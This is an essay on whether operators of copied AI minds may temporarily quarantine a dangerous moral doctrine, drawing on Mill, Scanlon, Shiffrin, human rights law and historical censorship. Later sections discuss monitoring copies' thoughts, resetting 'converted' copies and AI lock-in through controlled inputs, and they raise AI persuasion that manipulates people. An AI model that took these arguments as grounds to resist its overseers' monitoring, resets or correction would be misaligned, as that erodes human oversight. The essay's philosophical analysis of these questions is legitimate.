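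Mill's second argument is that a mistaken opinion often contains part of the truth, and that the accepted opinion seldom contains all of it. He thought that the eighteenth century's admirers of civilisation were closer to the truth than Rousseau, but that Rousseau had noticed what they had missed. The doctrine about promises may likewise be wrong about when promises lapse but right that carers think too little about what clients would want if they knew more. A ban would lose both parts, while a delay gives the gatekeeper time to separate them and release the useful part early. Mill would still worry about who separates them, because he considered the quiet suppression of half the truth a greater evil than violent conflict between the halves.

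The third argument is that people who never hear their opinion contested hold it as a prejudice, even if it is true. On moral questions, most of the case for a view consists of answers to the case against it. This argument has little force against a short delay, since the carers will understand promises about as well on Friday as they did on Monday. It has much more force against a ban, and it also counts against inoculating carers with a weak version of the quarantined argument and a reply. Mill says that people need to hear objections from someone who believes them and defends them in earnest, not just from their own teachers, who add refutations. Inoculation helped McGuire's readers keep their beliefs, but Mill wanted people to understand theirs. The converted carers are the kind of sincere opponents he had in mind, which is another reason not to reset all of them when the trial ends.

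Mill's fourth argument is that an unchallenged belief loses its meaning and stops affecting what people do. He contrasts the first Christians with their descendants, who inherited the creed and respect its words but take their standards of conduct from their neighbours. Copied minds partly escape this problem. An operator could save a carer's state in the week it argued its way to a conviction, and start every later copy from there. The belief would be as vivid for the millionth copy as for the first, but the copies would be ready only for that week's objections.

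Mill also describes an arrangement close to staged exposure. The Catholic Church of his time let trusted clergy read heretical books to answer them, but rarely gave lay people permission. He objected that this gave the clergy more education without more freedom, because they still had to accept the Church's conclusions. He also thought it impractical, because nobody could stop other people from reading what the educated read. An operator of copied minds might be able to. A trial would then be better than the Church's rule only if its readers were free to come back and recommend the book.

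The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Freedom of Speech* explains that Mill did accept restrictions on speech when harm would follow before anyone had time to discuss it. In his example, a newspaper should be free to print that corn dealers starve the poor, but someone who shouts it to an angry crowd outside a dealer's house may deserve punishment. A million carers who receive the doctrine in the same minute, react alike and act within the hour are more like the crowd than like newspaper readers. This would justify slowing the doctrine down until the carers can argue about it, but not banning it, since a ban prevents the discussion altogether.

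### Harm that works through persuasion

In 1972 the philosopher T. M. Scanlon proposed a stricter rule, the Millian Principle, which a course handout from MIT OpenCourseWare quotes. Under this principle, a government may not restrict speech on any subject on the grounds that listeners would come to hold false beliefs, or that they would later commit harmful acts because the speech convinced them those acts were worth doing. Scanlon argued that people who regard themselves as autonomous must see themselves as the ones who decide what to believe, so they could not accept a government's authority to protect them from persuasion.

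If this principle applied to the carers, most of the case for quarantine would disappear. The gatekeeper fears that carers will believe something false and that clients will suffer when the carers act on it, but neither fear would justify a restriction. A delay would be as unacceptable as a ban because the gatekeeper would be giving the same reasons for it. Quarantine could still cover ideas whose harm doesn't come from persuasion. Scanlon's example was a simple recipe for nerve gas, which gives people the means to do harm without persuading them to do it. Another is a flashing cartoon that causes seizures.

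The principle assumes that listeners use their judgement. An argument that converts 90 percent of copies whether or not its conclusion is true seems to bypass judgement, even though it is speech. But any government could say this about arguments it disliked, so a gatekeeper should have to measure how often such an argument convinces copies of false conclusions before blocking it on these grounds.

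Scanlon later gave up the principle. In *Comment on Shiffrin's Thinker-Based Approach to Freedom of Speech*, Scanlon (2011) calls it too restrictive because it would undermine reasonable laws against false advertising. Scanlon instead appeals to the varied interests of speakers, audiences and bystanders, and to evidence about how governments are likely to use a power to regulate speech. Godfrey-Smith (2026) still builds on the 1972 paper, while noting that Scanlon has mostly disowned it.

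The later view handles the carers' case better because it takes the widow into account. She is neither a speaker nor a listener, but a carer's new belief may determine whether her daughter hears about the fall. A gatekeeper can weigh the widow's interests against the carers' interest in hearing the argument. A week's delay damages the carers' interest much less than a ban does, so a delay needs less justification.

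### What thinkers need from one another

*A Thinker-Based Approach to Freedom of Speech* (Shiffrin, 2011) starts from the thinker, who is both speaker and listener, whereas theories of free speech usually start from one or the other. Shiffrin argues that thinkers need speech to pursue their interests in believing what is true, using their imagination, becoming distinct individuals, acting morally and having others know them as they are. Many people cannot fully form a complicated thought until they have put it into words, and they need other people's reactions to find out whether it is any good.

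Part of the evidence comes from prisons. Most prisoners have little control over their lives, but those in solitary confinement also lose regular conversation, and they often deteriorate mentally, with hallucinations and paranoia. Shiffrin worries that a substantial restriction on expression lies on a spectrum with solitary confinement. A quarantine on one doctrine would be near the mild end, since the carers can talk about everything else. It would be more severe if the gatekeeper blocked every conversation about promises to be safe, because a carer who had begun to doubt its own promise could not work out its view by talking to a colleague.

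Two of these interests are especially important for copies, the first being the interest in becoming a distinct individual. Unlike a person, who is distinct from birth, a new copy has only its later experience to set it apart from a million others. A gatekeeper who gives every copy the same approved ideas therefore takes away much of what could make each one distinct.

The other is an interest in responding authentically, which means forming beliefs through processes that outside forces have not largely scripted. This interest counts both for and against quarantine, because a manipulative doctrine could script a carer's conclusions, and so could a gatekeeper who controls everything the carer reads. Shiffrin holds that a restriction can be objectionable for its rationale as well as its effects. On this view, holding the doctrine back for a week so that carers can examine it properly is less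 objectionable than doing so because carers with doubts are harder to manage.

### The inner mind in human rights law

Human rights law protects what people think more strongly than what they say or hear. Article 18 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a United Nations treaty of 1966, protects freedom of thought, a freedom that governments may not suspend even in an emergency. The committee that oversees the treaty stated in 1993 that governments may not limit this freedom in any way. Article 19 protects the freedom to seek and receive information, but governments may restrict that freedom by law where necessary for purposes such as protecting public health or the rights of others.

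Keeping the doctrine from unexposed carers restricts the information they can receive, so it would fall mainly under Article 19. A short delay with a published reason, a deadline and a right of appeal might pass the necessity test, but an indefinite ban on a moral doctrine would be much harder to defend.

The absolute protection is more relevant to the exposed carers. In a 2021 report to the UN General Assembly, Ahmed Shaheed, then special rapporteur on freedom of religion or belief, proposed that freedom of thought includes the rights not to reveal one's thoughts, not to be punished for them, and not to have them impermissibly altered, and that it requires an environment that supports free thinking. Monitoring a carer's internal activity for signs of conversion would reveal its thoughts. Resetting it because it had converted would erase them and would look much like punishment. If the law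 applied to copies, a gatekeeper might be allowed to keep the doctrine from a million carers for a week but not to reset one convert against its will.

No treaty specifies whether rights to freedom of thought and inquiry extend to waiting copies. The case for extending them is strongest for emulated humans, who might remember having had these rights. Bostrom and Shulman think that freedom of thought would need adapting for very capable AI systems, much as campaign finance laws limit the speech of billionaires. One of their reasons is that an AI might create conscious beings within its own mind and mistreat them. Regulators might then have to monitor the AI's private thoughts to protect those beings, a situation that never arises with human brains.

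### Minds whose inputs someone else has to choose

These theories mostly assume an adult who already has access to newspapers, books and neighbours, and a government that might interfere. An AI model starts without that access. Its developer has to choose the training data, and an operator has to put something in each instance's context, so there is no neutral default for them to leave alone. A developer who leaves a doctrine out of the training data has not obviously censored it, since every selection leaves out almost everything.

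A teacher has to choose what a class reads, but that doesn't entitle the teacher to lock the library or stop pupils from talking about other books. Similarly, the operator has to choose what to supply to copies, but can usually avoid blocking what a copy asks for or what a colleague is trying to tell it. A quarantine consists mostly of blocking, so the need to choose the carers' training does little to excuse the quarantine.

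Scanlon's principle can apply even to unavoidable choices, because it concerns the reasons for a choice. Under it, an operator may leave the doctrine out of a carer's morning briefing because it is irrelevant to the day's visits, but not because the carer might believe it. Shiffrin argues that rightfully detained prisoners keep the right to free speech, even though others control most of their lives, because they are still thinkers. By the same reasoning, an operator's control over a copy does not cancel the copy's interest in thinking freely, if it has such an interest.

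Mill's arguments do not depend entirely on that condition. If today's AI models have no experiences, a quarantine may not wrong any of them. But people will rely on the models' conclusions, and the models will correct their mistakes less often if they never encounter criticism. A lively debate about promises could greatly benefit the people who depend on the next million instances, even if it does little for an instance that answers one question and ends after ten minutes.

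### The case for shielding minds

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, gives a reason why freedom to hear an argument can conflict with freedom to think. Christiano distinguishes deliberation, in which people work out what they want and learn from each other, from competition, in which they make money, run campaigns and fight wars. Competition rewards people for adopting whichever ideologies spread best. With AI, competition could speed up until it determined what everyone valued, so Christiano wants to separate it from deliberation. Trustworthy AI systems would compete on people's behalf and keep them safe, while the people deliberated at a comfortable pace and gave the systems new instructions once they knew what they wanted.

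Persuasion is the hard case because it can both inform and manipulate. Suppose Alice and Bob are deciding what to do with their shared future. Each needs the other's arguments, which may be good and which neither would have thought of alone. But each also has a motive to manipulate the other by filtering the facts, playing on the other's fears and becoming cleverer sooner. Christiano has no clean answer. The two could agree not to manipulate each other, or they could separate and think alone, perhaps for a very long time. Separation is a quarantine that both sides choose, but either could turn hostile in the meantime, which would make it hard to start talking again in good faith.

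Christiano also admits that competition provides a useful check. A community with terrible habits of reasoning would normally lose ground to its neighbours, but if AI systems protected its resources, it could stay wrong indefinitely. Wei Dai thinks this may be the main problem. Good habits of reasoning may have spread only because they helped societies compete, and without that pressure they might drift as fashions do. Dai guessed that failures of deliberation would reduce the future's potential value by more than half. Christiano guessed about 20 percent, with half of that loss coming from mistakes that the wisest people alive could avoid. These are only intuitions, but they suggest that a shielded population needs some substitute for competition, such as forecasts that others can check.

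Bostrom and Shulman suggest limiting people's exposure to extremely persuasive AI systems, for example by having a guardian AI present during the conversation. They would also restrict the use of such persuasive powers until more precise defences are available. Unlike a vague fear of persuasion, this gives the restriction a purpose and a point at which it should end.

The philosopher Alvin Goldman defended a more direct kind of protection in 1991 under the name epistemic paternalism. A judge often keeps a defendant's past convictions from the jury, although they are relevant, because jurors might give them too much weight. If a past conviction should raise the probability of guilt from 50 to 60 percent, but jurors who hear about it would jump to 90, withholding it leaves them 10 points too low instead of 30 too high. Goldman accepted that people should use all the evidence they have, but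 denied that others must give them all of it. Good's theorem does not refute this, because it applies only to people who will use the evidence correctly.

The courtroom is a favourable example for controlling information, though. Lawyers on both sides know about the excluded evidence and can argue for admitting it, and a higher court can review the judge's decision. The jury has one question to answer, and the rules of evidence existed before the case began. Jurors can also read about the past convictions once the trial is over, so the rule delays the information rather than banning it. Goldman thought that the case for such control depends on who exercises it, how they select information, and whether the audience has other sources. The case is weaker if one gatekeeper controls everything the carers hear, because they then have no other sources.

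Another objection is that the gatekeeper needs to know how the carers would misuse the argument, and may be making a similar mistake. Judges have watched many juries, and psychologists can run mock trials to see what jurors do with a criminal record. But nobody knows how strongly a new moral doctrine should be believed, so nobody can show that the carers would believe it too strongly. Even if the gatekeeper were always right, the carers might resent its control. Adults often object when someone manages their beliefs for their own good, and they can object without denying that it works.

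### Agreeing in advance to wait

Consent might answer this last objection. Before being copied, the original carer could agree that if a dangerous idea appears, a few of its successors will hear it first and the rest will wait. Each successor would remember agreeing. The agreement also looks fair at the time, because the original does not know which role any successor will have. If 60 carers in a million are exposed, a random successor has a 0.006 percent chance of being one of them, so the original is agreeing that almost all of its successors will wait.

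The usual model is the story of Ulysses, who wanted to hear the Sirens although their song lured sailors to their deaths. He plugged his crew's ears with wax, had them tie him to the mast, and ordered them not to release him however much he begged. Some psychiatric patients make similar arrangements, known as Ulysses contracts. A person with bipolar disorder may, while well, authorise doctors to treat a later episode of mania even if the person refuses treatment at the time.

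These contracts have authority because patients sign them when their judgement is sound and object when it is impaired. The same reasoning applies to an exposed carer, which could agree in advance to a reset that it might refuse after converting. It does not apply to a carer that is still waiting, because the doctrine cannot have damaged the judgement of a carer that has not heard it. If a waiting carer now wants to know what its colleagues are discussing, the wish comes from the same mind that signed, with judgement no worse than before and more knowledge of what waiting is like.

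The agreement may still bind the waiting carer as an ordinary promise to its colleagues, who are waiting too and whom it could expose if it listened. But a promise to protect others doesn't require the carer to remain ignorant. The gatekeeper could offer it a choice between waiting outside and going into quarantine to hear the doctrine, on the understanding that it would stay there until the trial ended. The carer would lose a week's work, and its colleagues would be as safe as before. The gatekeeper should keep such volunteers out of the trial's results, because carers who insist on hearing an argument may be unusually easy or unusually hard to convince. (A carer who has accepted the doctrine about promises may, of course, decide that its promise to stay has lapsed.)

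Consenting to ignorance of an idea is harder when nobody has thought of it yet. In surveys in Germany and Spain that Gerd Gigerenzer and Rocio Garcia-Retamero published in 2017, between 85 and 90 percent of people said they would not want to know about bad events in their future, such as when their partner will die. But these people understood what they were choosing not to know. The original carer cannot know whether the idea its successors miss will be a clever fallacy, a cure or a proof that their deepest value is incoherent.

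Medical trials show that people can consent to not knowing something, within limits. Patients agree not to know whether they are getting a drug or a placebo, but they know the possibilities and their ignorance ends with the study. An independent committee can see the results, and in an emergency a doctor can find out which treatment a patient received. The original carer could reasonably agree to wait on similar terms, without knowing the idea, if the agreement set a maximum delay and gave somebody independent full access. The agreement should also exclude some subjects, such as reports of the gatekeeper's own misconduct, which no sensible carer would agree to let the gatekeeper hold back.

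Copying also makes consent easy to manufacture. An employer could ask a thousand people to accept permanent ignorance and make a million copies of the only one who agreed. Every worker would sincerely consent, although the other 999 people had refused. Bostrom and Shulman cite this kind of case as a reason informed consent does not reliably protect AI systems, even those as capable as a human adult. A developer could also train an AI to agree. The terms of a quarantine therefore need to be acceptable to varied and independent minds, as well as to the mind that was copied.

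### Whether isolation helps inquiry

Waiting might be easier to justify if it helped the population find the truth, as isolation sometimes does among people. The philosopher Kevin Zollman studied this in 2007 with a computer model of scientists choosing between two methods. Everyone knows how often the old method works, but the new one could be slightly better or slightly worse. In each round, scientists who think the new method is better try it, and everyone updates correctly on their own results and those of the colleagues they talk to. Scientists who think the new method is worse use the old one and produce no evidence about the new one. If the new method is better but all of them come to think it is worse, the testing stops and the group never finds out that it was wrong.

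Suppose carers are comparing two exercises for preventing falls. The old one works 50 percent of the time and the new one 50.1 percent, though for all they know it might be 49.9. Even in a test of 1,000 trials, the new exercise will look worse than the old one about 46 percent of the time. If everyone hears about every result, an early run of bad luck can make the whole group give up on the new exercise. If each carer hears only from two neighbours in a ring, bad results spread slowly, and someone who has not heard them keeps testing. Zollman found that sparsely connected groups took longer to settle but were more often right. In a later paper he suggested that something similar had happened to the theory that bacteria cause stomach ulcers. Researchers largely abandoned it after a 1954 study failed to find the bacteria in more than 1,000 patients, and it returned only in the 1980s.

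Sarita Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor showed in 2017 that the effect appears when the problem is hard, because the group is small, the trials are few or the methods are almost equally good, and disappears as any of these changes. If the new exercise worked 55 percent of the time, for example, fewer than one in a thousand sets of 1,000 trials would make it look worse than the old one, so everyone might as well hear the results at once. They concluded that reducing communication is poor general advice for real scientists. A million carers make a large group, so the effect gives little reason to keep them apart.

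The model also supports a different kind of separation from a quarantine. Zollman's isolated scientists are useful because some of them keep testing an unpopular method. Carers who are not allowed to hear about the doctrine cannot test it, so a quarantine puts all of them in the position of scientists who have given up on the method. Isolation might instead benefit the exposed copies, if the gatekeeper divides them into groups that think about the doctrine separately.

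A 2016 experiment with people supports this. Maxime Derex and Robert Boyd had groups of six play a computer game in which they combined ingredients into remedies. Players could improve their remedies along two separate paths, and the best remedies required discoveries from both. In fully connected groups, players could see what everyone else had made. They copied the most successful player, ended up on the same path, and never produced the most complex remedies. Some partially connected groups did produce them, because their players had followed different paths and later shared what they had found. The later contact was as necessary as the separation, since subgroups that never met again would each have had only half of the solution.

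Copies gain less from this than people do. In Zollman's model, the scientists begin with different opinions about the new method, but fresh copies from one saved state all begin with the same opinion. If each gives the new exercise a 40 percent chance of being better, none of them tries it, and it makes no difference who talks to whom.

The two paths in Derex and Boyd's game raise the same difficulty. If three isolated teams are each equally likely to pick either path, there is a 75 percent chance that they cover both. If the teams are copies that each have a 90 percent chance of picking the first path, the chance of covering both falls to 27 percent. With thirty such teams it rises to about 96 percent. Adding teams can therefore make up for their similarity as long as their choices vary independently to some degree, but if they all reliably choose the same path, no number of teams will cover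 both.

The operator can do better by giving the groups different experiences before separating them. For the doctrine about promises, the gatekeeper could divide the sixty exposed carers into six groups of ten. One group might be carers who have spent years with dementia patients, another might be carers who have worked mostly with quarrelling families, and a third could be told to defend the least popular interpretation. The groups would work separately for most of the week and then compare conclusions. The carers outside could contribute without hearing the doctrine, by sending in difficult promises from their own work for the groups to consider.

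## How a quarantine turns into censorship

The gatekeeper promises the carers a decision about the doctrine by Friday. On Friday the results are unclear, so the gatekeeper takes another week, and then another. Six months later the carers still cannot hear the doctrine, although nobody has decided to ban it.

A quarantine and a ban may look the same to the copies kept waiting. An outsider can tell them apart without reading the idea by checking whether the restriction has a time limit and a stated reason, whether the copies know that something is being withheld and can appeal, and whether the gatekeeper has nothing to gain. A restriction that fails most of these tests is censorship, even if the gatekeeper calls it a quarantine. Some material, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen, may justify a permanent restriction, but the gatekeeper should then defend it openly as permanent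 instead of repeatedly extending a temporary one.

### How the five features wear away

A time limit can fail even when each extension looks sensible. If the gatekeeper renews a one-week hold 95 percent of the time, the average hold lasts 20 weeks and 7 percent of holds last more than a year. In 1616 the Catholic Church suspended Copernicus's book on the motion of the earth "until corrected". It issued a short list of corrections four years later, but the original text stayed on the Church's Index of Forbidden Books for more than two centuries.

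English law had more success with a time limit. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) recounts that the authorities made printers get approval before publication because presses worked too fast for anyone to suppress a book afterwards. An operator has the same motive, since ideas can spread among copies even faster. Parliament passed the Licensing Act of 1662 for only two years. It renewed the Act several times, but each renewal gave opponents a chance to object, and it let the Act lapse in 1695.

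Gatekeepers tend to withhold their reasons when those reasons would embarrass them. In the nineteenth century the Catholic Church put a book by Raffaello Caverni, an Italian priest who wrote about evolution, on its Index of banned books. According to *Raffaello Caverni and the Society for the progress of the sciences* (2012), the Church gave no public reason because it feared another Galileo affair. A gatekeeper can also give a reason too vague to dispute, such as "risk of value drift", which would cover almost any argument worth hearing.

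There is often a good reason to keep a ban secret, because announcing it draws attention to the idea, as LessWrong found with Roko's basilisk. But people cannot challenge a restriction if they don't know whether it exists. *Fermat's dilemma* (2018) quotes letters in which the seventeenth-century mathematician James Gregory, who had heard a rumour from Venice, asks a friend to find out whether his books are suppressed in Italy, and why. Secret leniency is just as hard to establish. The historian Daniel Stolzenberg argues that the Roman Inquisition quietly helped a Dutch bookseller circulate an openly Copernican atlas in 1660. Graney was still examining that claim in 2024, in *Stolzenberg's "The Holy Office in The Republic of Letters" Revisited*.

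Appeals fail if the gatekeeper treats the wish to appeal as a symptom. Converted carers will most want the doctrine released, so the gatekeeper can easily dismiss them as damaged. The waiting carers are harder to dismiss, but they don't know what they would be appealing for.

A gatekeeper's interests can affect which ideas it examines. *The Vatican and the Fallibility of Science* (2024) describes the Congregation of the Index, which managed the Catholic Church's list of banned books, as a haphazard committee that reviewed only books someone had complained about. One of its advisers recommended giving an author named Leroy a private warning, because it seemed unfair to condemn him while similar books that nobody had reported circulated freely. Under such a system, the ideas most likely to be quarantined are those that annoy influential people. In 1701 the Church banned works by Bernardino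 Ciaffoni that insulted the Jesuits. Even a gatekeeper with no enemies may have a stake in the outcome, because its budget and importance depend on having dangerous ideas to hold back.

### Why the gatekeeper is hard to audit

An auditor faces the same dilemma as the testers in a trial. If the auditor reads the doctrine and recommends releasing it, the gatekeeper can dismiss the auditor as another convert. An auditor who declines to read it can check only the paperwork. The gatekeeper therefore wins unless people have agreed beforehand on what evidence would count against the gatekeeper.

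Secret courts give some idea of what happens when only one side can present its case. Between 1979 and 2012, the US court that authorises surveillance of suspected foreign agents rejected about a dozen of nearly 34,000 applications. Officials withdrew or revised some weak requests before a ruling, so the low number of rejections doesn't prove that the judges approved requests without scrutiny. But outsiders couldn't check how carefully the judges reviewed them.

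Resets make the problem much worse. The exposed carers are best placed to say whether the trial was fair and whether the doctrine harmed anyone. If the gatekeeper resets all sixty, no carer will object in a survey the following week. This would be true whether the gatekeeper was cruel or careful, so the absence of complaints is no evidence of consent.

Human censors can rarely erase dissent completely. The Church burned the philosopher Giordano Bruno in 1600, and he became a symbol of religious persecution. Resetting a carer who complains leaves no body or grieving relatives, only a healthy colleague who doesn't remember complaining. The gatekeeper can also choose which saved state to restart from. If it keeps choosing the state that caused the least trouble, the population will become more docile over the years without anyone being persuaded.

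### An institution that stops thinking

*AGI and Lock-in* describes how far an institution could take this if it feared changes to its values. It could keep its AI systems away from every input that made them disagree with one another or with less-informed copies. It could then forbid any reasoning that might plausibly change its values, which would halt progress in philosophy. With enough power, it could stop everyone else from pursuing philosophy too. In the most extreme version, it would also halt technological and social change so that it never faced a dilemma its founders had not considered. Even self-contradictory values could survive under these conditions, because nobody would be free to find the contradiction.

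Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that such an institution is feasible, without claiming that anyone is likely to build it. They also raise the possibility that all institutions that take philosophy seriously would eventually reach similar values, in which case only those that refused to do so could permanently keep their differences.

An institution could reach this condition gradually, first securing enough stability to last a few decades and adding more later. Once it had built systems for monitoring and testing minds, such as a quarantine office set up for one dangerous doctrine, extending their use would cost relatively little.

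The three doubt that a dominant institution would usually need to police ideas among outsiders, because its loyal AI systems could far outnumber the people opposing it. One exception, which they think is unlikely, is if AI systems stay loyal only when they never encounter certain arguments. The institution might then have to stop anyone from inventing or spreading those arguments. An operator that believes its copies need staged exposure already believes something similar about them, so it has a motive to control what people outside the population say.

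In *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal*, Karnofsky imagines a simpler mechanism. Whoever controls a virtual world could program it to reset itself, along with everyone in it, if a new leader took power or a different religion became dominant. The inhabitants need not age or die, and if the computer were in a distant part of the galaxy, there might be nobody close enough to interfere. Karnofsky finds this disturbing but notes that the same mechanism could permanently prevent dictatorship or protect basic rights. But somebody would have to define those rights in advance. Software that reset the world whenever its laws departed from a list written in 1800 would have undone the abolition of slavery.

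A community can close itself off without a tyrant. Writers on AI safety have discussed the case of a pastor who asks an AI whether the congregation will keep its faith as AI spreads. The AI answers that this depends on how the congregation uses the technology, and supplies content filters, school lessons and a system for monitoring doubts. Until now, such communities have had to accept duller books, worse schooling and fewer jobs to stay isolated. AI could write gripping novels that fit the community's beliefs and teach advanced mathematics without mentioning evolution. If nobody had to work and people lived for centuries, jobs and new generations would no longer bring in outside ideas.

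The congregation's fear of outsiders might also be well founded, because by then AI systems could be studying each person to find the most effective way to manipulate them. Parents have reasons to want a filter that screens out such systems. But the same filter can screen out an honest AI that cares about the members, so optimists can't count on one eventually talking to them and patiently helping them out. Each member may sincerely prefer this arrangement, and it could last for a thousand years.

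### Helping minds reason instead

Wei Dai's proposed remedy is to strengthen people's reasoning so that they need less protection from arguments. AI systems would help people think through philosophical questions and would correct their errors, using a sound theory of what philosophy is and how to do it well, which Dai calls metaphilosophy. A carer could then listen to the doctrine while an AI assistant pointed out steps that didn't follow or anecdotes used in place of arguments.

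The remedy depends on a theory of good reasoning that nobody has yet, and Dai thinks developing one may take at least several decades, judging by progress in neighbouring fields. Dai has argued for a long pause in AI development partly for this reason. Critics doubt that people would agree on a theory even then, because many would reject any theory that counted against their religion or politics. Dai replies that a good theory might appeal to nearly everyone, or might turn out to threaten such beliefs only after long study, when people had already accepted it.

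Until then, whoever builds the assistant decides which mistakes it corrects. A gatekeeper could call the doctrine a reasoning error and have the assistant talk every carer out of it, which would be harder to notice than a ban. Using assistants from several independent developers would reduce this risk, especially if carers could compare the assistants' advice. Assistants could start now with questions where reasoners already agree on what counts as a mistake, such as whether a conclusion follows from its premises.

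### Hanson's objection to a long reflection

The philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill have proposed a "long reflection", in which people would first make human extinction very unlikely, then spend centuries or longer working out what is valuable before doing anything irreversible, such as settling the galaxy. This resembles a quarantine, except that it holds back actions instead of ideas.

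Hanson (2021), in *'Long reflection' is crazy bad idea*, objects that ordinary life is full of changes that nobody can reverse in practice. Many small choices about work, family and technology push society in the same direction, and within a few decades the result would be extremely hard to reverse. Preventing this for centuries would take something like a world government, far more intrusive than one that only stopped nuclear war or pandemics. People raised under it would come to see a static world as normal and even ideal. If ending the reflection required broad agreement, a small group could keep it from ever ending.

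Some defenders reply that a long reflection could allow almost any change that isn't strictly irreversible. This would make it less oppressive, but the rule would be hard to apply, because nearly everything except extinction can be reversed with enough effort. Others say that the alternatives, including uncontrolled competition between copied minds, could be worse than a few dull centuries. They may be right, but that wouldn't mean the supervisors would ever give up their power.

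In a discussion of Dai's post *The Long (Self-)Correction*, Ord answers that the long reflection should continue the messy process of philosophy, politics, religion and civil society that has improved morality over thousands of years. Ord is wary of formalising this process because a formal version could get stuck. Dai likewise hopes to preserve the conditions for this progress and give nobody the power to derail it permanently. On this view, Hanson's objection applies to supervised reflection, not to reflection in general. It also applies to a supervised quarantine, though much less to one that ends in a week. The danger grows with each extension, as copies forget what it was like to argue freely and the gatekeeper's staff become the only ones who know how.

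### Licensed readers of forbidden books

For centuries, the Catholic Church ran a form of staged access, licensing selected people to read banned books. The licences often covered only named titles for a limited number of years. The historian Hannah Marcus has shown that Italian physicians asked for permission to read medical books by Protestants, arguing that they needed the books to treat patients. Some readers received copies in which a censor had inked out the offending passages.

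The licences kept useful knowledge in circulation, but they did not test whether a book was safe for general release. Officials chose readers for their learning and loyalty, so they could learn little from those readers' calm reactions about how anyone else would respond. A physician's good experience with a book did not lead to its general release either. The licences probably also made the ban easier to sustain, because the people best able to show that a book was valuable could already read it.

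Blasutto and de la Croix (2023), in *Catholic Censorship and the Demise of Knowledge Production in Early Modern Italy*, estimated how much the Index harmed Italian scholarship. They collected data on scholars at Italian universities and academies and counted each scholar's publications in modern library catalogues, including later editions. They compared Italy with the rest of Europe and identified the scholars whose work the Church had ever banned.

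| Scholars active in | Share of Italian scholars with banned work | Median publications per scholar, Italy | Median publications per scholar, all Europe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1400–1469 | 7% | 72 | 27 |
| 1470–1539 | 11% | 93 | 53 |
| 1540–1609 | 8% | 73 | 61 |
| 1610–1679 | 7% | 40 | 59 |
| 1680–1749 | 5% | 27 | 51 |

The first Roman Index appeared in 1559, and later editions also banned older books. Among scholars active in 1470–1539, the typical banned author had about 13 times as many publications as the typical Italian scholar. Among those active in 1680–1749, the ratio was about 6. The Church had mostly banned prominent authors, and talented people seem to have responded by choosing safer subjects. Michelangelo Ricci, a capable mathematician in Rome, gave up mathematics and became an authority on Church law.

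Blasutto and de la Croix then built a model in which authors draw on the books of the previous generation and printers choose between conformist and revolutionary work. In the model, banning 18 percent of revolutionary books cut the share of revolutionary authors from 52 percent to 29 percent over about two centuries. Without censorship, average output per scholar would have been 43 percent higher on a logarithmic scale (which isn't the same as 43 percent more books). Steady incomes would have raised it by only 12 percent. About half of the damage came from losing the banned books, and half from people moving into safer subjects.

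These estimates depend on the model, and the number of surviving editions is a crude measure of a scholar's quality. War, plague and changing trade routes also hurt Italy. In the table, the share of authors with banned work fell by more than half. In the model, this happened partly because fewer people were writing anything to ban, so the fall alone does not show growing tolerance. Similarly, a gatekeeper may quarantine fewer doctrines each year because its population has stopped inventing them.

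### Restricted copies in Moscow and Beijing

The Soviet Union and China also gave trusted readers access to ideas they kept from everyone else. From the 1920s, major Soviet libraries held forbidden books in closed collections that researchers could use with official permission. Some documents went only to the Party. In February 1956 Nikita Khrushchev described Stalin's crimes to a closed session of the Party congress, and officials then read the speech aloud at Party meetings across the country.

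Copies also went to allied governments. A journalist in Warsaw borrowed one and took it to the Israeli embassy. Israel passed it to the United States, and the *New York Times* printed it in June. The speech helped to unsettle Communist rule in Poland and Hungary that year, although people in both countries had many other grievances. Soviet officials kept the full text out of their own press until 1989, 33 years after it was published abroad.

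In the 1960s and 1970s, Chinese publishers translated foreign works for senior officials and selected researchers, in plain covers marked for internal use. These included Friedrich Hayek's *The Road to Serfdom* and Jack Kerouac's *On the Road*. One stated purpose was to help readers criticise the books. During the Cultural Revolution, copies got out of ransacked libraries and officials' homes. Young people passed them around and copied them by hand, and some who later became well-known poets and reformers said the books had changed how they thought.

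The leaked texts reached people who had never heard a good reply to them, and the restriction made the texts seem important. Readers had been given access in stages, but nobody had used the delay to prepare the next group. These cases may exaggerate the effect, because historians write about the leaks that mattered, and many restricted books presumably did not interest the people who found them.

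### When people stop looking

A ban can also keep working after enforcement ends if people lose interest in what it covers. Stanford SCCEI's *Does Bypassing Internet Censorship in China Change Individual Beliefs, Attitudes, and Behaviors?* describes an experiment between 2015 and 2017 in which Chen and Yang randomly assigned 1,400 university students in Beijing to keep using the censored internet or to receive uncensored access.

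Few students looked for sensitive news unless encouraged, but those who were encouraged changed considerably. According to Lantern, the median student moved from the 47th to the 56th percentile on the study's measures of knowledge, beliefs and behaviour. The American Economic Association reports that students became more pessimistic about the economy, more sceptical of the government and more likely to plan to leave China. Yang concluded that opponents of censorship have to think about demand for information as well as supply, and tell people where to look.

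Little of what the students learned reached their roommates. Lantern reports that when a student learned about a sensitive event from foreign news, her roommate became 12.7 percentage points more likely to answer a quiz question about it correctly. If that is roughly the chance of passing on a fact, each informed student would need about eight close contacts for the fact to keep spreading, which is more than most dormitory rooms hold. Chen and Yang's own model suggests that Chinese censorship could survive even if many more citizens gained uncensored access.

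A gatekeeper who releases the doctrine after six months may therefore find that hardly any carers ask to hear it. That would not show that the ban was harmless or that the carers had agreed with it. A real release would mean telling the carers what the gatekeeper had withheld and giving them time to discuss it.

### Where copies differ from readers

Human censorship is usually incomplete because the censor controls only part of the world. Dutch presses printed books the Catholic Church had banned, and foreign newspapers printed Khrushchev's secret speech. *AGI and Lock-in* lists foreign intervention, the death of leaders, new technology and rebellion as common reasons why regimes fall. A single operator running every copy could remove most of these. Ageing may matter less than people assume, since an analysis by Anders Sandberg suggests that the average dictator would stay in power only about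 four years longer without it.

An operator can also destroy an idea more completely than a censor could. Readers of a banned book still remembered it and sometimes hid it, but an operator can erase the memory with a reset and delete the file. But a large population of similar minds is more likely to think of the idea again. The operator would then have to repeat the resets indefinitely, and each round would remove whatever the copies had learned from the last.

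The figures from Beijing probably underestimate how far an idea would spread among copies. Student roommates may avoid politics or distrust each other's sources, while copies may trust one another much more. The quiz also measured knowledge of events rather than belief in a doctrine.

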